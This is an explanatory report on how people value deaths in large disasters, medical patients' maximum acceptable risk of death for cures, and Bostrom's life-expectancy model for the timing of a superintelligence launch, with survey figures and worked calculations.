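The original averages are ordinary means of ratios, which can mislead in the way described for cancer and road deaths. For the revised averages, the researchers gave the death each person thought worse a score of 1 and the other a fraction, so if someone thought one death four times as bad as the other, the scores were 1 and 0.25. They then divided the average score of one kind of death by the average score of the other. By either method, the number killed at once added no weight to a death. The setting added about 50 percent by the first method and much less by the second.

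Some participants doubted that money could do much about large accidents, whose causes are rare and hard to predict. They may have chosen the small-accident program because they trusted it more, so their choices don't clearly show that they gave no extra weight to deaths in a single disaster. But most people also rejected that extra weight in the opening question, which did not mention spending.

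The result held up in later British studies, including one right after a disaster. In 1998, a sample of 130 people gave a rail death 0.83 times the weight of a road death, and only 20 percent saw the possibility of large accidents as a good reason to favor rail safety. Soon afterwards, a crash at Ladbroke Grove in west London killed 31 people and dominated the news. Researchers then repeated the study with 150 people from the London commuter area. The share who saw large accidents as a good reason rose to 23 percent, and the relative weight of a rail death rose to 1.00, or 1.16 among people who traveled at least 1,000 miles a year by rail. The second sample deliberately included more regular rail users, so the crash may not account for the whole increase.

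*Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports the largest test, a pair of surveys from 2006. Interviewers questioned 1,033 people at home, and another 1,957 answered online. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, a death in a large collision counted 1.18 times as much as the death of one responsible adult passenger in a train accident, and a death in a large tunnel fire 1.11 times as much. The death of a drunk passenger who fell from the platform counted only 0.33 times as much, so people cared far more about who was to blame than about how many died together. The home and online answers agreed closely, but Jones-Lee and Spackman later came to distrust online surveys of this kind. In a 2007 online survey about injuries, more than a fifth of those comparing two injuries rated the plainly milder one as worse.

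### Terrorism, hurricanes and drinking water

The effect of the number killed at once is harder to isolate when the hazards also differ in cause. Viscusi ran a nationally representative American survey in which people traded deaths from terrorist attacks and from natural disasters against traffic deaths. Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities* reports that people valued preventing a terrorism death about as much as preventing a traffic death, and almost twice as much as preventing a death in a natural disaster. Preventing a natural-disaster death was therefore worth roughly half as much as preventing a traffic death, even though a hurricane can kill many people in a day and road deaths come one or two at a time.

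Viscusi's explanations have little to do with how many people die at once. He pointed to the dread of terrorism, people's lack of control over it, and a feeling that people who live in the path of natural disasters have partly brought the risk on themselves. Most Americans also face a greater personal risk from traffic than from terrorism, which may have hidden some extra weight on terrorism deaths. Even people who thought their own risk from terrorism was small valued preventing terrorism deaths much more than preventing natural disaster deaths. In a later survey, which Newswise summarizes, respondents put more weight on deaths in mass shootings than on deaths in international terrorist attacks, although both kill several people violently at once.

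Official values do not answer the question either. Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) point out in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* that American agencies' well-established ways of valuing the risk of death are for risks that differ from terrorism in important ways.

For *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs* (2000), Subramanian and Cropper surveyed 1,013 Americans by telephone in the fall of 1993, asking them to choose between programs for a state other than their own. Each choice was between a public health program, such as teaching children about smoking, and an environmental one, such as controlling industrial air pollution. None of the six pairs included a single large disaster, but they did compare public health programs, which protect people one at a time, with measures such as cleaning the air, which protects everyone who breathes it.

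If both programs saved the same number of lives, between 54 and 72 percent of people chose the environmental one. When the researchers varied the numbers, the median respondent judged 159 lives saved by the smoking program as good as 100 saved by pollution control. The largest ratio was 213 lives saved by home radon control to 100 saved by a ban on pesticides on fruit. Some of this preference was not about deaths, since more than half of those who chose an air pollution program mentioned other benefits, such as cleaner air.

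In three of the pairs, between 21 and 30 percent of respondents stayed with the pollution program even when the alternative saved 100 times as many lives. The other respondents tended to switch to whichever program saved more lives, but the share who switched did not reliably grow as the difference in lives saved increased.

Experts seem to pay more attention to the death toll. Hammitt, in *Comparative Risk Analysis*, surveyed 56 people at a 1996 conference on comparing risks, nearly all of them professionals or students in the field. Their median answer to the smoking and pollution question was 99 lives against 100. They also compared coal power, whose deaths are spread out, with nuclear power, which could have a catastrophic accident. The median participant thought 100 expected deaths from coal were as serious as 100 from nuclear power, though a quarter thought it would take 200 or more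 coal deaths to be as serious as 100 nuclear deaths. Hammitt suspected that the public would be much less tolerant of nuclear power.

The same people sorted 24 risks into high, medium and low priorities for government, with eight in each group. Ninety-three percent gave low priority to asteroids and comets, the only hazard on the list that could kill everyone at once. Hammitt thought this might be a mistake, given the odds and the scale of the damage. But people may have ranked them low only because they thought an impact was very unlikely, or that governments could do little about it.

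### Regulators and the square of the death toll

Safety regulators often treat large accidents much more severely than these respondents did. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the limits that regulators set in other industries, to inform limits for the most capable AI models. Many regulators use one limit for the risk to any individual, commonly a 1-in-a-million chance of death per year, and another for accidents that kill groups of people. The limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from a probability of 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

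Some of these limits fall faster than the death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is

**highest acceptable probability per year = 1/100,000 ÷ N²**

| People killed | N | Highest acceptable probability per year | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
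| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

If regulators wanted only to hold expected deaths constant, they would divide by N, and the last column would stay constant. Dividing by N² writes the squared harm from the town example into law. It treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as being as bad as 10,000 accidents with ten deaths each, which would kill 100,000 people in all. Participants in the Underground study who squared the death toll would have given a death in a 30-person accident 30 times the weight of a separate death, but the participants' revised average weight was 0.79.

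The steep limits are therefore poor evidence of what the public wants. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs and benefits. A regulator who thinks every death is equally bad could also have good reasons to be strict. Estimates of rare accidents are unreliable, and Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety when the harm is larger and harder to undo.

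Extending the Dutch formula to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 64 sextillion per year (64 followed by 21 zeros). Dividing by N instead of N² gives 1 in 80 trillion. No one can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so either limit amounts to a ban. The formula also sets limits for a single nuclear plant, whose benefit is electricity. Koessler and colleagues argue that larger benefits can justify looser limits, and that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits.

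The limit on individual risk is easier to apply, because if a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. A limit of 1 in a million a year allows a risk of 1 in 50,000 over twenty years. The fast path in the opening example adds 1 in 100, which is 500 times as much. British nuclear regulators call a risk to the public unacceptable only above 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 0.2 percent over twenty years, and the fast path adds five times that. But the fast path also lowers people's risk of dying of disease, which a nuclear plant does not usually do for its neighbors. A person who cares only about survival would subtract that benefit before comparing the risk with any limit.

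### From thirty deaths to everyone

The transport studies are decent evidence that people do not automatically give extra weight to deaths that happen together. But they cover accidents with tens of deaths, which leave almost all of the population alive. A crash that kills 30 people leaves about as many grieving relatives as 30 crashes that kill one person each, and the country continues to function in both cases. People who care about deaths and grief should count the two about equally, as many of the respondents did.

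An AI catastrophe might leave nobody to grieve, which could make it seem less bad than the same number of separate deaths. It might also prevent any later generations, which could make it seem far worse. Neither possibility comes up in a rail accident, so a ratio close to 1 for 30 deaths is very weak evidence about the ratio for 8 billion. In experiments that Schubert and colleagues published in 2019, most people did not judge the step from 80 percent of humanity dying to everyone dying to be worse than the step from no deaths to 80 percent, though more did when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

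Other findings depend less on the size of the disaster. People gave more weight to victims who were not to blame, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no say in the risk. The minority who kept their program at 100 to 1 would probably be at least as unwilling to switch if the disaster were human extinction. Someone who thinks slowing AI down would not prevent a catastrophe might also choose the fast path for the same reason that some Londoners chose to prevent small accidents, without thinking the catastrophe any less terrible.

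## Patients who accept a risk of death for a cure

The surveys about cancer and road accidents used risks far below 1 percent, but medical researchers ask about much larger ones. Some treatments kill a noticeable share of the people who take them, so patients have to weigh a chance of dying soon against a cure or more years of good health. The FDA increasingly requests studies of the risks patients will accept, and considers them when it decides whether to approve a treatment (Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez, 2022, *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*).

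### The standard gamble

Imagine a person with a chronic illness who can either go on living with it or take a treatment that cures with probability 1 − *p* and kills, instantly and painlessly, with probability *p*. A researcher varies *p* until the person finds the two options equally good. If death has a value of 0 and full health a value of 1, then

**value of living with the condition = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p***

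Someone who is indifferent at a 5 percent risk of death gives the condition a value of 0.95, and someone who would accept a risk of up to 30 percent gives it 0.70. By the same logic, the mall shoppers' median exchange rate of 0.32 implies a value of 0.68 for life with chronic bronchitis.

*Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes two ways of varying the risk. The interviewer can start with a guaranteed cure and raise the chance of death step by step, or alternate between high and low risks until the answers narrow to one value. Health economists like the standard gamble because it follows directly from expected utility theory, but patients often find it hard. In one study that sent the gamble by post, many plainly had trouble understanding the task.

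### Moving one risk, or varying everything at once

In the standard gamble, one option is always certain and the other always ends in full health or death. Few real treatment choices fit this pattern. Hauber and Coulter (2019), in *Using the threshold technique to elicit patient preferences*, introduce a more flexible method. The patient chooses between a standard treatment and one with a larger benefit and a larger risk. The researcher raises or lowers the risk of the second treatment until the patient switches, much as the computer in the mall did with bronchitis and car crashes. The risk at which the patient switches is their maximum acceptable risk.

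Researchers who run a discrete choice experiment do not look for each person's switching point. Each person sees a handful of pairs of made-up treatments that differ in several features at once, such as years until relapse, side effects and the chance of death, and picks one from each pair. A statistical model then finds the weight for each feature that best explains everybody's picks. Suppose a benefit adds 0.8 to a treatment's total and each percentage point of death risk subtracts 0.2. In the most common kind of model, people would pick the treatment with the benefit about 69 percent of the time if the risks were equal. If it also carried 4 more points of risk, the totals would be level and the choice would be a coin toss. So

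**maximum acceptable risk = value the benefit adds ÷ value lost per point of risk = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 percent**

Real weights are rarely this neat. Fairchild and colleagues work through an experiment in which 419 people chose between heart devices that could improve their physical functioning but might kill them within 30 days. Functioning ranged from class IV, the most severe heart failure, to class I, the mildest. A move from class III to class II added 1.53 to a device's total. Raising the risk of death from 1 to 2 percent took away only 0.36, and each of the next two points took away about 1.13. The benefit offsets the first point and about one more, so the maximum acceptable increase in the risk of death is 2.0 percentage points.

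A move from class IV to class III added 7.75, more than the highest risk in the experiment, 10 percent, took away. The reported maximum of 9.7 extra percentage points (10.7 percent in all) therefore assumes that people mind each point of risk above 10 percent as much as the ones just below it. Extrapolating by less than one point does little harm. A researcher who asked about AI risks of 1 to 10 percent and then reported a maximum of 30 percent would have much weaker evidence for that figure.

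Each maximum also assumes that the treatment has no other drawback. If a heart device also causes severe bleeding, patients will accept a smaller risk of death for the same improvement, because the improvement has to make up for the bleeding too. By the same logic, a person who expects AI to take their job should accept a smaller chance of an AI catastrophe for the same cures than somebody who expects no other harm.

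The two methods can give different answers for the same person. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, used both with the same 249 people, who considered devices for treating diseased arteries. The devices lowered the chance of a repeat procedure but raised the chance of dying within five years above a baseline of 8 percent. The average maximum acceptable risks were similar, but for 48 percent of the people the two answers were more than 2 percentage points apart. Either method can probably describe a population, but neither is reliable enough on its own to determine how much risk a given person would accept.

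### A cure for HIV

Modern drugs give most people with HIV a near-normal lifespan, so a cure would mainly spare them pills, side effects, worry and stigma. In *What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV*, Murray, Kratka and colleagues (2019) surveyed 200 patients at clinics associated with two Boston hospitals. The patients' average age was 52, and half had known about their infection for 19 years or more. The researchers asked them to imagine that experts had developed a treatment that would kill some of the people who took it and cure the rest.

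If the chance of dying was 1 in 100, 73 percent would definitely or probably take the treatment and 16 percent would not. If it was 99 in 100, 26 percent would still take it. The researchers then asked each person for the largest chance of death they would accept. The median answer was 10 percent, but 18 percent of people said zero and 26 percent gave an answer above 50 percent.

By the logic of the standard gamble, the median patient valued life with HIV at 0.90. The patients' own health ratings fit this quite well. On a scale from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 100, they expected their health in five years to be 77.7 on their current drugs and 89.1 if cured. Someone who took those averages literally should accept a risk of up to 1 − 77.7 ÷ 89.1, or 13 percent. But individual patients who expected a cure to improve their health more did not accept more risk. Those who accepted more risk were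 more likely to have jobs, to be better off and to expect serious side effects from their current drugs. With the other factors held equal, patients with jobs accepted about 15 percentage points more risk.

Some of the willingness to risk death came from mistaken beliefs. Of the patients who answered the question, 41 percent thought their drugs were at least as likely as not to stop working within 20 years. Murray and colleagues considered such fears exaggerated and cited a study of the earliest drug combinations, in which the chance of failure over ten years was below 10 percent. Patients who are too pessimistic about life without a cure will accept too much risk to get one. Respondents could likewise accept too much risk for AI medicine if they underestimate how much ordinary medicine will improve without it.

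Another problem was that 24 of the 179 people who named a maximum contradicted themselves, for instance by firmly refusing a 1 percent risk and then accepting a higher one. It is also hard to see what someone gains from a treatment that is 99 percent likely to kill them. Kratka, Ubel and colleagues, in *HIV Cure Research*, put the same questions to 22 other people with HIV and let them explain their answers. Six of the 22 accepted a 99 or 100 percent chance of death, according to aidsmap's *I'm prepared to die to be cured of HIV*. One of the 22 imagined touring the world after the treatment to talk about being cured. Most of those who would accept near-certain death were in effect answering whether they would die in a research project that found a cure for others. Some pictured a trial even though the interviewers had told them the treatment already existed.

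Those answers can't be used to measure what people would risk for their own health, but they warn anyone who wants to ask about AI that respondents consider other people even when the question is only about themselves. When asked about AI medicine, some will think of a sick sister, or of everyone with her disease, and accept more risk for their sake. Respondents may also be less willing to die than they say. aidsmap adds that people with HIV are much less willing to risk harm when researchers ask about something specific, such as pausing their drugs for a study.

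### Two more years without cancer

In CAR-T therapy, doctors engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. It can be dangerous in the first few months but may spare the patient years of continuous drug treatment. Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues (2025) studied this tradeoff in *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, a discrete choice experiment with 176 people who had multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Most had already had their first treatment, so they chose on behalf of an imaginary friend of the same age and outlook who had just been diagnosed.

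Each person made eight choices. The treatments differed in the number of years until the cancer came back (3, 5 or 10), the limits they put on daily life, the chance of a serious hospital stay, and the chance of dying from the treatment within three months (0, 1, 5 or 10 percent). The researchers set the highest risks of death above those of any real early treatment to find the point at which patients would refuse.

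The model sorted the patients into three groups. About 65 percent weighed benefits against risks, 28 percent chose by the risk of death alone, and 7 percent seemed to choose at random. For two more years before the cancer returned, those who weighed both would accept up to an 8 percent risk of dying from the treatment if their daily life had only minor limits, and up to 5 percent if it had moderate limits, such that they gave up some usual activities. Anyone who asks people about living longer through AI should therefore tell them what condition they would be in during the extra years.

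The economists who ran the risk-risk surveys usually excluded people who would not trade. Sutphin and colleagues counted them, which is better because readers can see that the 8 percent describes only about two-thirds of the sample. But the 28 percent may include some people who would have taken a good enough offer, since only 10 people picked the lower risk of death in all eight choices. Only 17 percent of the patients who received an invitation opened the survey. Janssen, a drugmaker with its own CAR-T therapy for myeloma, helped pay for the study and employed two of its authors.

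### Sicker patients accept more

Respondents in the heart study would accept a much larger risk to escape the worst symptoms than to get rid of the last mild ones. People with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, showed the same pattern when asked about drugs that can cause deadly infections or lymphoma. *Crohn's disease patients' risk-benefit preferences* reports the highest yearly risk they would accept for as long as they took the drug.

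| Improvement | Highest added risk accepted |
|---|---|
| Heart failure, class IV to class III | 9.7% within 30 days |
| Heart failure, class III to class II | 2.0% within 30 days |
| Heart failure, class II to class I | 1.3% within 30 days |
| Crohn's disease, severe symptoms to remission | 0.69% to 0.81% a year |
| Crohn's disease, moderate symptoms to remission | 0.39% to 0.55% a year |

The Crohn's figures look much smaller than the others only because they are annual risks. A risk of 0.75 percent a year adds up to about 14 percent over 20 years. If people state a maximum acceptable risk for AI without saying whether it is per year or in total, their figures could easily differ by a factor of ten even when they agree.

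*Preferences for potential benefits and risks for gene therapy* (Gonzalez Sepulveda, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 174 adults with sickle cell disease and 109 parents of children who have it. The disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain and organ damage. The survey was about a gene therapy in which doctors repair a patient's own blood-forming cells. For a fixed risk of death, the researchers calculated how high the chance of removing all symptoms had to be before people chose the therapy.

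Adults with mild symptoms of sickle cell disease wanted about a 67 percent chance of losing their symptoms in return for a 10 percent risk of death, and adults with moderate symptoms wanted a 34 percent chance, according to the American Society of Hematology's *Individuals with Severe Sickle Cell Disease Express High Risk Tolerance* (2023). AJMC's *Despite Risk, Patients With SCD Hopeful About Gene Therapies* defines "mild" as no more than one pain crisis in the past year, no chronic pain, and no stroke or acute chest syndrome (a serious lung complication). When people with milder disease imagined it getting worse, they required less than half the chance of success they had wanted before.

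When the risk of death tripled from 10 to 30 percent, adults with moderate symptoms raised the chance of success they required only from 34 to 37 percent. If every point of risk counts equally, tripling the risk should at least triple the required chance of success, to 102 percent, so these patients should have refused the therapy at the higher risk. Perhaps they do mind each further ten points of risk far less than the first ten. It seems more likely that they thought of both 10 and 30 percent as "a serious risk", much as many people in Newcastle thought of both 10 and 25 years as "far off".

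The parents accepted the most risk of any group. They would choose gene therapy with a 10 percent risk of death even if its chance of success was only about 8 percent. A child has decades of the disease ahead, and Americans who have it live to about 60 on average. Parents were far more cautious in *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, which reports interviews with 17 parents of children with Duchenne, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Seven of them found even a 1 percent risk of death highly worrying or unacceptable, and several wanted to wait until their child was old enough to help decide. A parent's choice for a child is the closest medical equivalent to imposing a risk on someone else, and these two studies, one of them very small, point in opposite directions.

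### Age and time left

Old and dying patients might accept the highest risks because they have less time left to lose, and some evidence supports this. In *Willingness to participate in HIV research at the end of life (EOL)*, 71 percent of people with HIV said they would try an experimental and probably dangerous treatment to help find a cure if they had less than six months to live. Of the people without HIV, 41 percent said the same. They had no infection to cure, so they must have been thinking of others.

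Patients who really are dying can be much more cautious. *Perspectives and preferences on palliative chemotherapy-immunotherapy in gallbladder cancer patients* reports on 30 people whose chemotherapy could prolong their lives or ease their symptoms. All 30 would take a new drug that gave them one more month. Yet 43 percent accepted a 1 percent risk of death from chemotherapy, and only another 27 percent would go up to 5 percent. They may have been cautious partly because the likely benefit was only months of life, but people with near-normal life expectancy accepted more risk in the Boston HIV survey.

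Age does not have the expected effect either. Patients who simply added up years of life would accept more risk as they got older, because they would have fewer years to lose. In the myeloma study, however, younger patients were more likely to trade, and older ones were more likely to choose by the risk of death alone. Sutphin and colleagues suggested that younger patients see more to gain from extra years without the cancer, but the experiment offered everyone the same extra years.

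Patients with an irregular heartbeat in China, Taiwan and South Korea gave similar answers. Those aged 56 and over cared more about lowering their risk of death than younger patients did, according to *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*. Murray and colleagues found no link between age and accepted risk among people with HIV. These studies don't support the assumption that older people, who have less time to wait for AI medicine, would be more willing than younger people to accept risk for it.

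### From one patient's risk to everyone's

Some writers compare building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. The patient studies support one part of that comparison, which is that many people will accept a chance of death of several percent, and sometimes much more, if the benefit is large enough. Many others will accept no risk of death, including 18 percent of the people with HIV who named a maximum and 28 percent of the myeloma patients.

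Most people who answer a public survey are not seriously ill, so they most resemble the patients with mild disease, who accepted an extra 1.3 points of risk in the heart study and wanted a 67 percent chance of success in the sickle cell study. But nearly everyone will eventually get sick and die of something, and the sickle cell patients accepted much more risk after they pictured their own decline. Respondents who have just read a vivid description of old age would probably accept more risk of an AI catastrophe than those who have not, and neither answer would be a mistake.

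A patient who takes a dangerous drug risks only their own life. If the drug kills them, some of their family will grieve, but their children will still grow up. A myeloma patient might accept an 8 percent risk of dying when no one else would die, but consider a death in a shared catastrophe 11 times as bad, as in the dam example. That patient would accept only about a 0.7 percent risk if everyone else would die too.

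Patients can also refuse a cure, whereas individuals cannot opt out of the risk of an AI catastrophe. The 16 percent of people with HIV who would refuse a cure with a 1 percent risk of death can keep taking their pills. If the cure were compulsory and carried a 10 percent risk of death, the median answer, nearly half of the patients would face a higher risk than they had agreed to. The median from patients who choose freely is therefore a poor guide to the risk a population would tolerate.

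Finally, many patients can wait. Someone with well-controlled HIV can let others try a cure first and see how many die, and a parent can wait until a child is old enough to have a say. Most of the surveys did not include this option and had people choose between taking the treatment now and never having it. A patient who accepts a 10 percent risk on those terms might turn it down if doctors expected a version with a 2 percent risk in five years. Researchers who ask about AI in the same way will probably overstate the risk people would accept if development could slow down until it was safer.

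## Risk thresholds calculated from gains in life expectancy

The patients in those studies decided for themselves how much risk a cure was worth. A risk limit can also be calculated without asking anyone, using assumptions about how many years of life AI would add and how much each year counts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes such a calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He takes a person-affecting view, so the calculation leaves out everyone who is not yet alive. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence is not a safe default, because about 170,000 people die every day. The paper therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette.

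### Forty years against 1,400

In the simplest model, the world can either never launch superintelligence or launch it now and accept a probability *x* that everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

**(1 − *x*) × new life expectancy > old life expectancy**

Rearranging gives the limit on the risk:

***x* < 1 − (old life expectancy ÷ new life expectancy)**

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy before the launch at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, remaining life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. The risk threshold is then 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 percent.

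The life expectancy of 1,400 years is based on the death rate of young adults. In rich countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine would bring everyone's annual mortality down to about that level and keep it there. If the annual risk of death stays constant, the average number of years a person has left is 1 divided by that risk. For a risk of 0.07 percent, that is 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Half of the population would die within about 970 years.

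Bostrom calls this conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. It is conservative only if one accepts that AI will reverse aging in people alive today, and no drug trial so far has come close to that. The paper therefore includes a second case in which AI adds only 20 years. The limit is then 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 percent. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, each later year counts double, and the limits in the two cases rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

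One table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", so it is easy to read 97 percent as a recommendation. Bostrom rejected that reading in the online discussion of the paper. He said the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, and that it ignores many things that matter. A critic in the same discussion objected that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and thought people would quote it in favor of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is worth working out even if it is not correct, because it may be part of a more plausible view.

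The critic has a point about how people will use the number. An average of life-years is also the same whether there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies or 97 people in every 100 are certain to die, which raises objections about consent and killing. Even if a reader sets those objections aside, the 97 percent figure depends heavily on how the calculation values years of life.

### How the limit moves

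It helps to write the limit as odds. At the indifference point,

***x* ÷ (1 − *x*) = gain if the launch succeeds ÷ loss if it fails**

If the life expectancy with AI medicine is 1,400 years, the gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the threshold odds of catastrophe are 34 to 1, which is again a 97 percent risk. The odds change if a person values the gain or the loss differently. The top row of the table below comes from Bostrom, and the other rows are new calculations from the same life expectancies.

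| How the person values the years | Limit if life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | Limit if it rises from 40 to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 97% | 33% |
| Years count by their 0.74 power | 93% | 26% |
| Years count by their square root | 83% | 18% |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 44% | 15% |
| Dying in a shared catastrophe is 11 times as bad as dying separately | 76% | 4% |
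| 3% discounting, and a shared death is 11 times as bad | 7% | 2% |

The second and third rows are for people who value extra years less the more of them they have. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once, even though the simple formula treats it as a fair bet. Someone who values a life by the square root of its length would accept a risk of death of at most 29 percent to double their remaining years. According to Bostrom, health economists who have measured such preferences usually find a power between 0.65 and 0.85. The square root is a power of 0.5, so on this calculation even someone more cautious than those estimates would accept a risk of up to 83 percent (1 − √40 ÷ √1,400) to extend 40 remaining years to 1,400.

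Discounting matters more. If annual mortality is constant, a life is worth

**discounted years = 1 ÷ (annual mortality + discount rate)**

At a 3 percent discount rate, a life expectancy of 40 more years, with today's mortality of 2.5 percent a year, is worth 1 ÷ 0.055, or 18.2 discounted years. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 32.6. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6, or 44 percent. An endless life would be worth only 33.3 discounted years because nearly all the value comes in the first century, so at this rate it hardly matters whether AI extends life to 1,400 years or forever.

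It is hard to justify a precise discount rate. The risk threshold is 61 percent at a rate of 1.5 percent a year and 32 percent at 5 percent. The surveys on delayed risks found rates between 4.5 and 8 percent, but those partly reflect the chance of dying of something else before the benefit arrives, which this calculation already includes in its mortality rates.

The factor of 11 comes from the dam example. It raises the loss from 40 years to 440, so a gain of 20 years justifies a risk of at most 20 ÷ 460, or about 4 percent. Adding discounting lowers that limit to 2 percent. For a life of 1,400 years, the two assumptions together lower the limit from 97 percent to 7 percent, though neither is extreme.

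### Twenty more years at 25 and at 80

A person's limit also depends on how many more years they already expect to live. If every year counts the same, the limit is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and those remaining years. The table gives new calculations for someone with 55 years left (about 25 years old, in a rich country) and someone with 9 (about 80).

| What AI medicine adds | 55 years left | 40 years left | 9 years left |
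|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 20 years | 27% | 33% | 69% |
| Enough to reach a life expectancy of 1,400 | 96% | 97% | 99% |

Age makes a large difference when the gain is modest but almost none when it is enormous. For the same 20 extra years, the older person would accept well over twice the risk, because they have fewer years left to lose. The top row may be the most relevant to the AI medicine that companies are testing. The limits there are a few percent for most people, before accounting for discounting or concern for their children.

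Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should therefore move faster. The myeloma and HIV patients did not follow this pattern, perhaps because people want more than extra years for themselves. Bostrom notes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a slower launch than their own prospects suggest, while young people with elderly parents might want a faster one. He adds that these effects could roughly cancel out.

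Another view is that a life is complete at about 70, after which more years add little. On this view the old gain little from a longer life, while the young still have a full life to lose, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years look unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which AI medicine would remove. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they plainly valued their time. But how they valued one remaining year doesn't settle how much a healthy 30-year-old cares about the difference between living 200 years and 1,400.

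### Waiting for a safer launch

A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of launching later, after more safety research. But people would keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model accounts for both the safety gains and the deaths. It assumes that people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year before the launch and 1 in 1,400 a year after a successful one, and that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining catastrophe risk every year.

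Suppose that the risk now is 50 percent and that safety work removes a tenth of it each year. After one year the risk is 45 percent, but 2.5 percent of people have died waiting. A person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 0.975 × 0.55, or 53.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch, so waiting improves the chance of survival. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the chance is 80 percent with an immediate launch and 0.975 × 0.82, also about 80 percent, after a year's wait, so waiting a full year gains almost nothing.

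In general, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

**(mortality before − mortality after) ÷ (mortality before + rate of safety progress)**

The threshold is 19 percent if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, and 3.4 percent if it halves the risk every year. (The formula uses the equivalent continuous rates, 0.105 and 0.693.) Faster progress makes it worth waiting for a lower risk. The next table gives some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with no discounting.

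| Risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The waits are longest when safety research progresses slowly, but not too slowly. There is little point in waiting if the research barely helps, and it finishes quickly if it helps a great deal. In the top row, people launch at once despite a 50 percent chance of killing everybody, because waiting would not improve the odds fast enough, which is an uncomfortable result.

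Discounting at 3 percent a year changes that entry from "launch now" to a wait of 29 years. With no safety progress, the best choice at a 50 percent risk becomes never to launch. But if life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice at 50 percent is again to launch now, even with no safety progress. Because small changes in taste can move the answer between "now", "in 29 years" and "never", these calculations can't do much to guide a decision.

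Bostrom also splits the wait into two phases. In the first, researchers can study only weaker systems because artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people in most kinds of mental work, does not exist yet. In the second, AGI exists but its makers have not yet deployed it widely. Safety research would speed up in this phase, because researchers could test AGI itself and use it to help them. In one set of assumptions, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years and 2 percent a year after that.

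If AGI were available today on those terms, the best pause would be about 4 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. These figures assume a 3 percent discount rate, a higher quality of life after launch and some risk aversion. If AGI were five years away and the decision-maker could speed it up, the best plan for a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

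If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent, the assumed safety progress during a 1.3-year pause still leaves a risk of 26 percent at launch (50 × 0.70 × 0.75). In the model, the pause ends there because the benefit of further safety progress would no longer make up for the ordinary deaths during the delay. This result depends on the assumed burst of progress in the first few months, and no one has measured how fast safety research would reduce the risk with a finished system to study.

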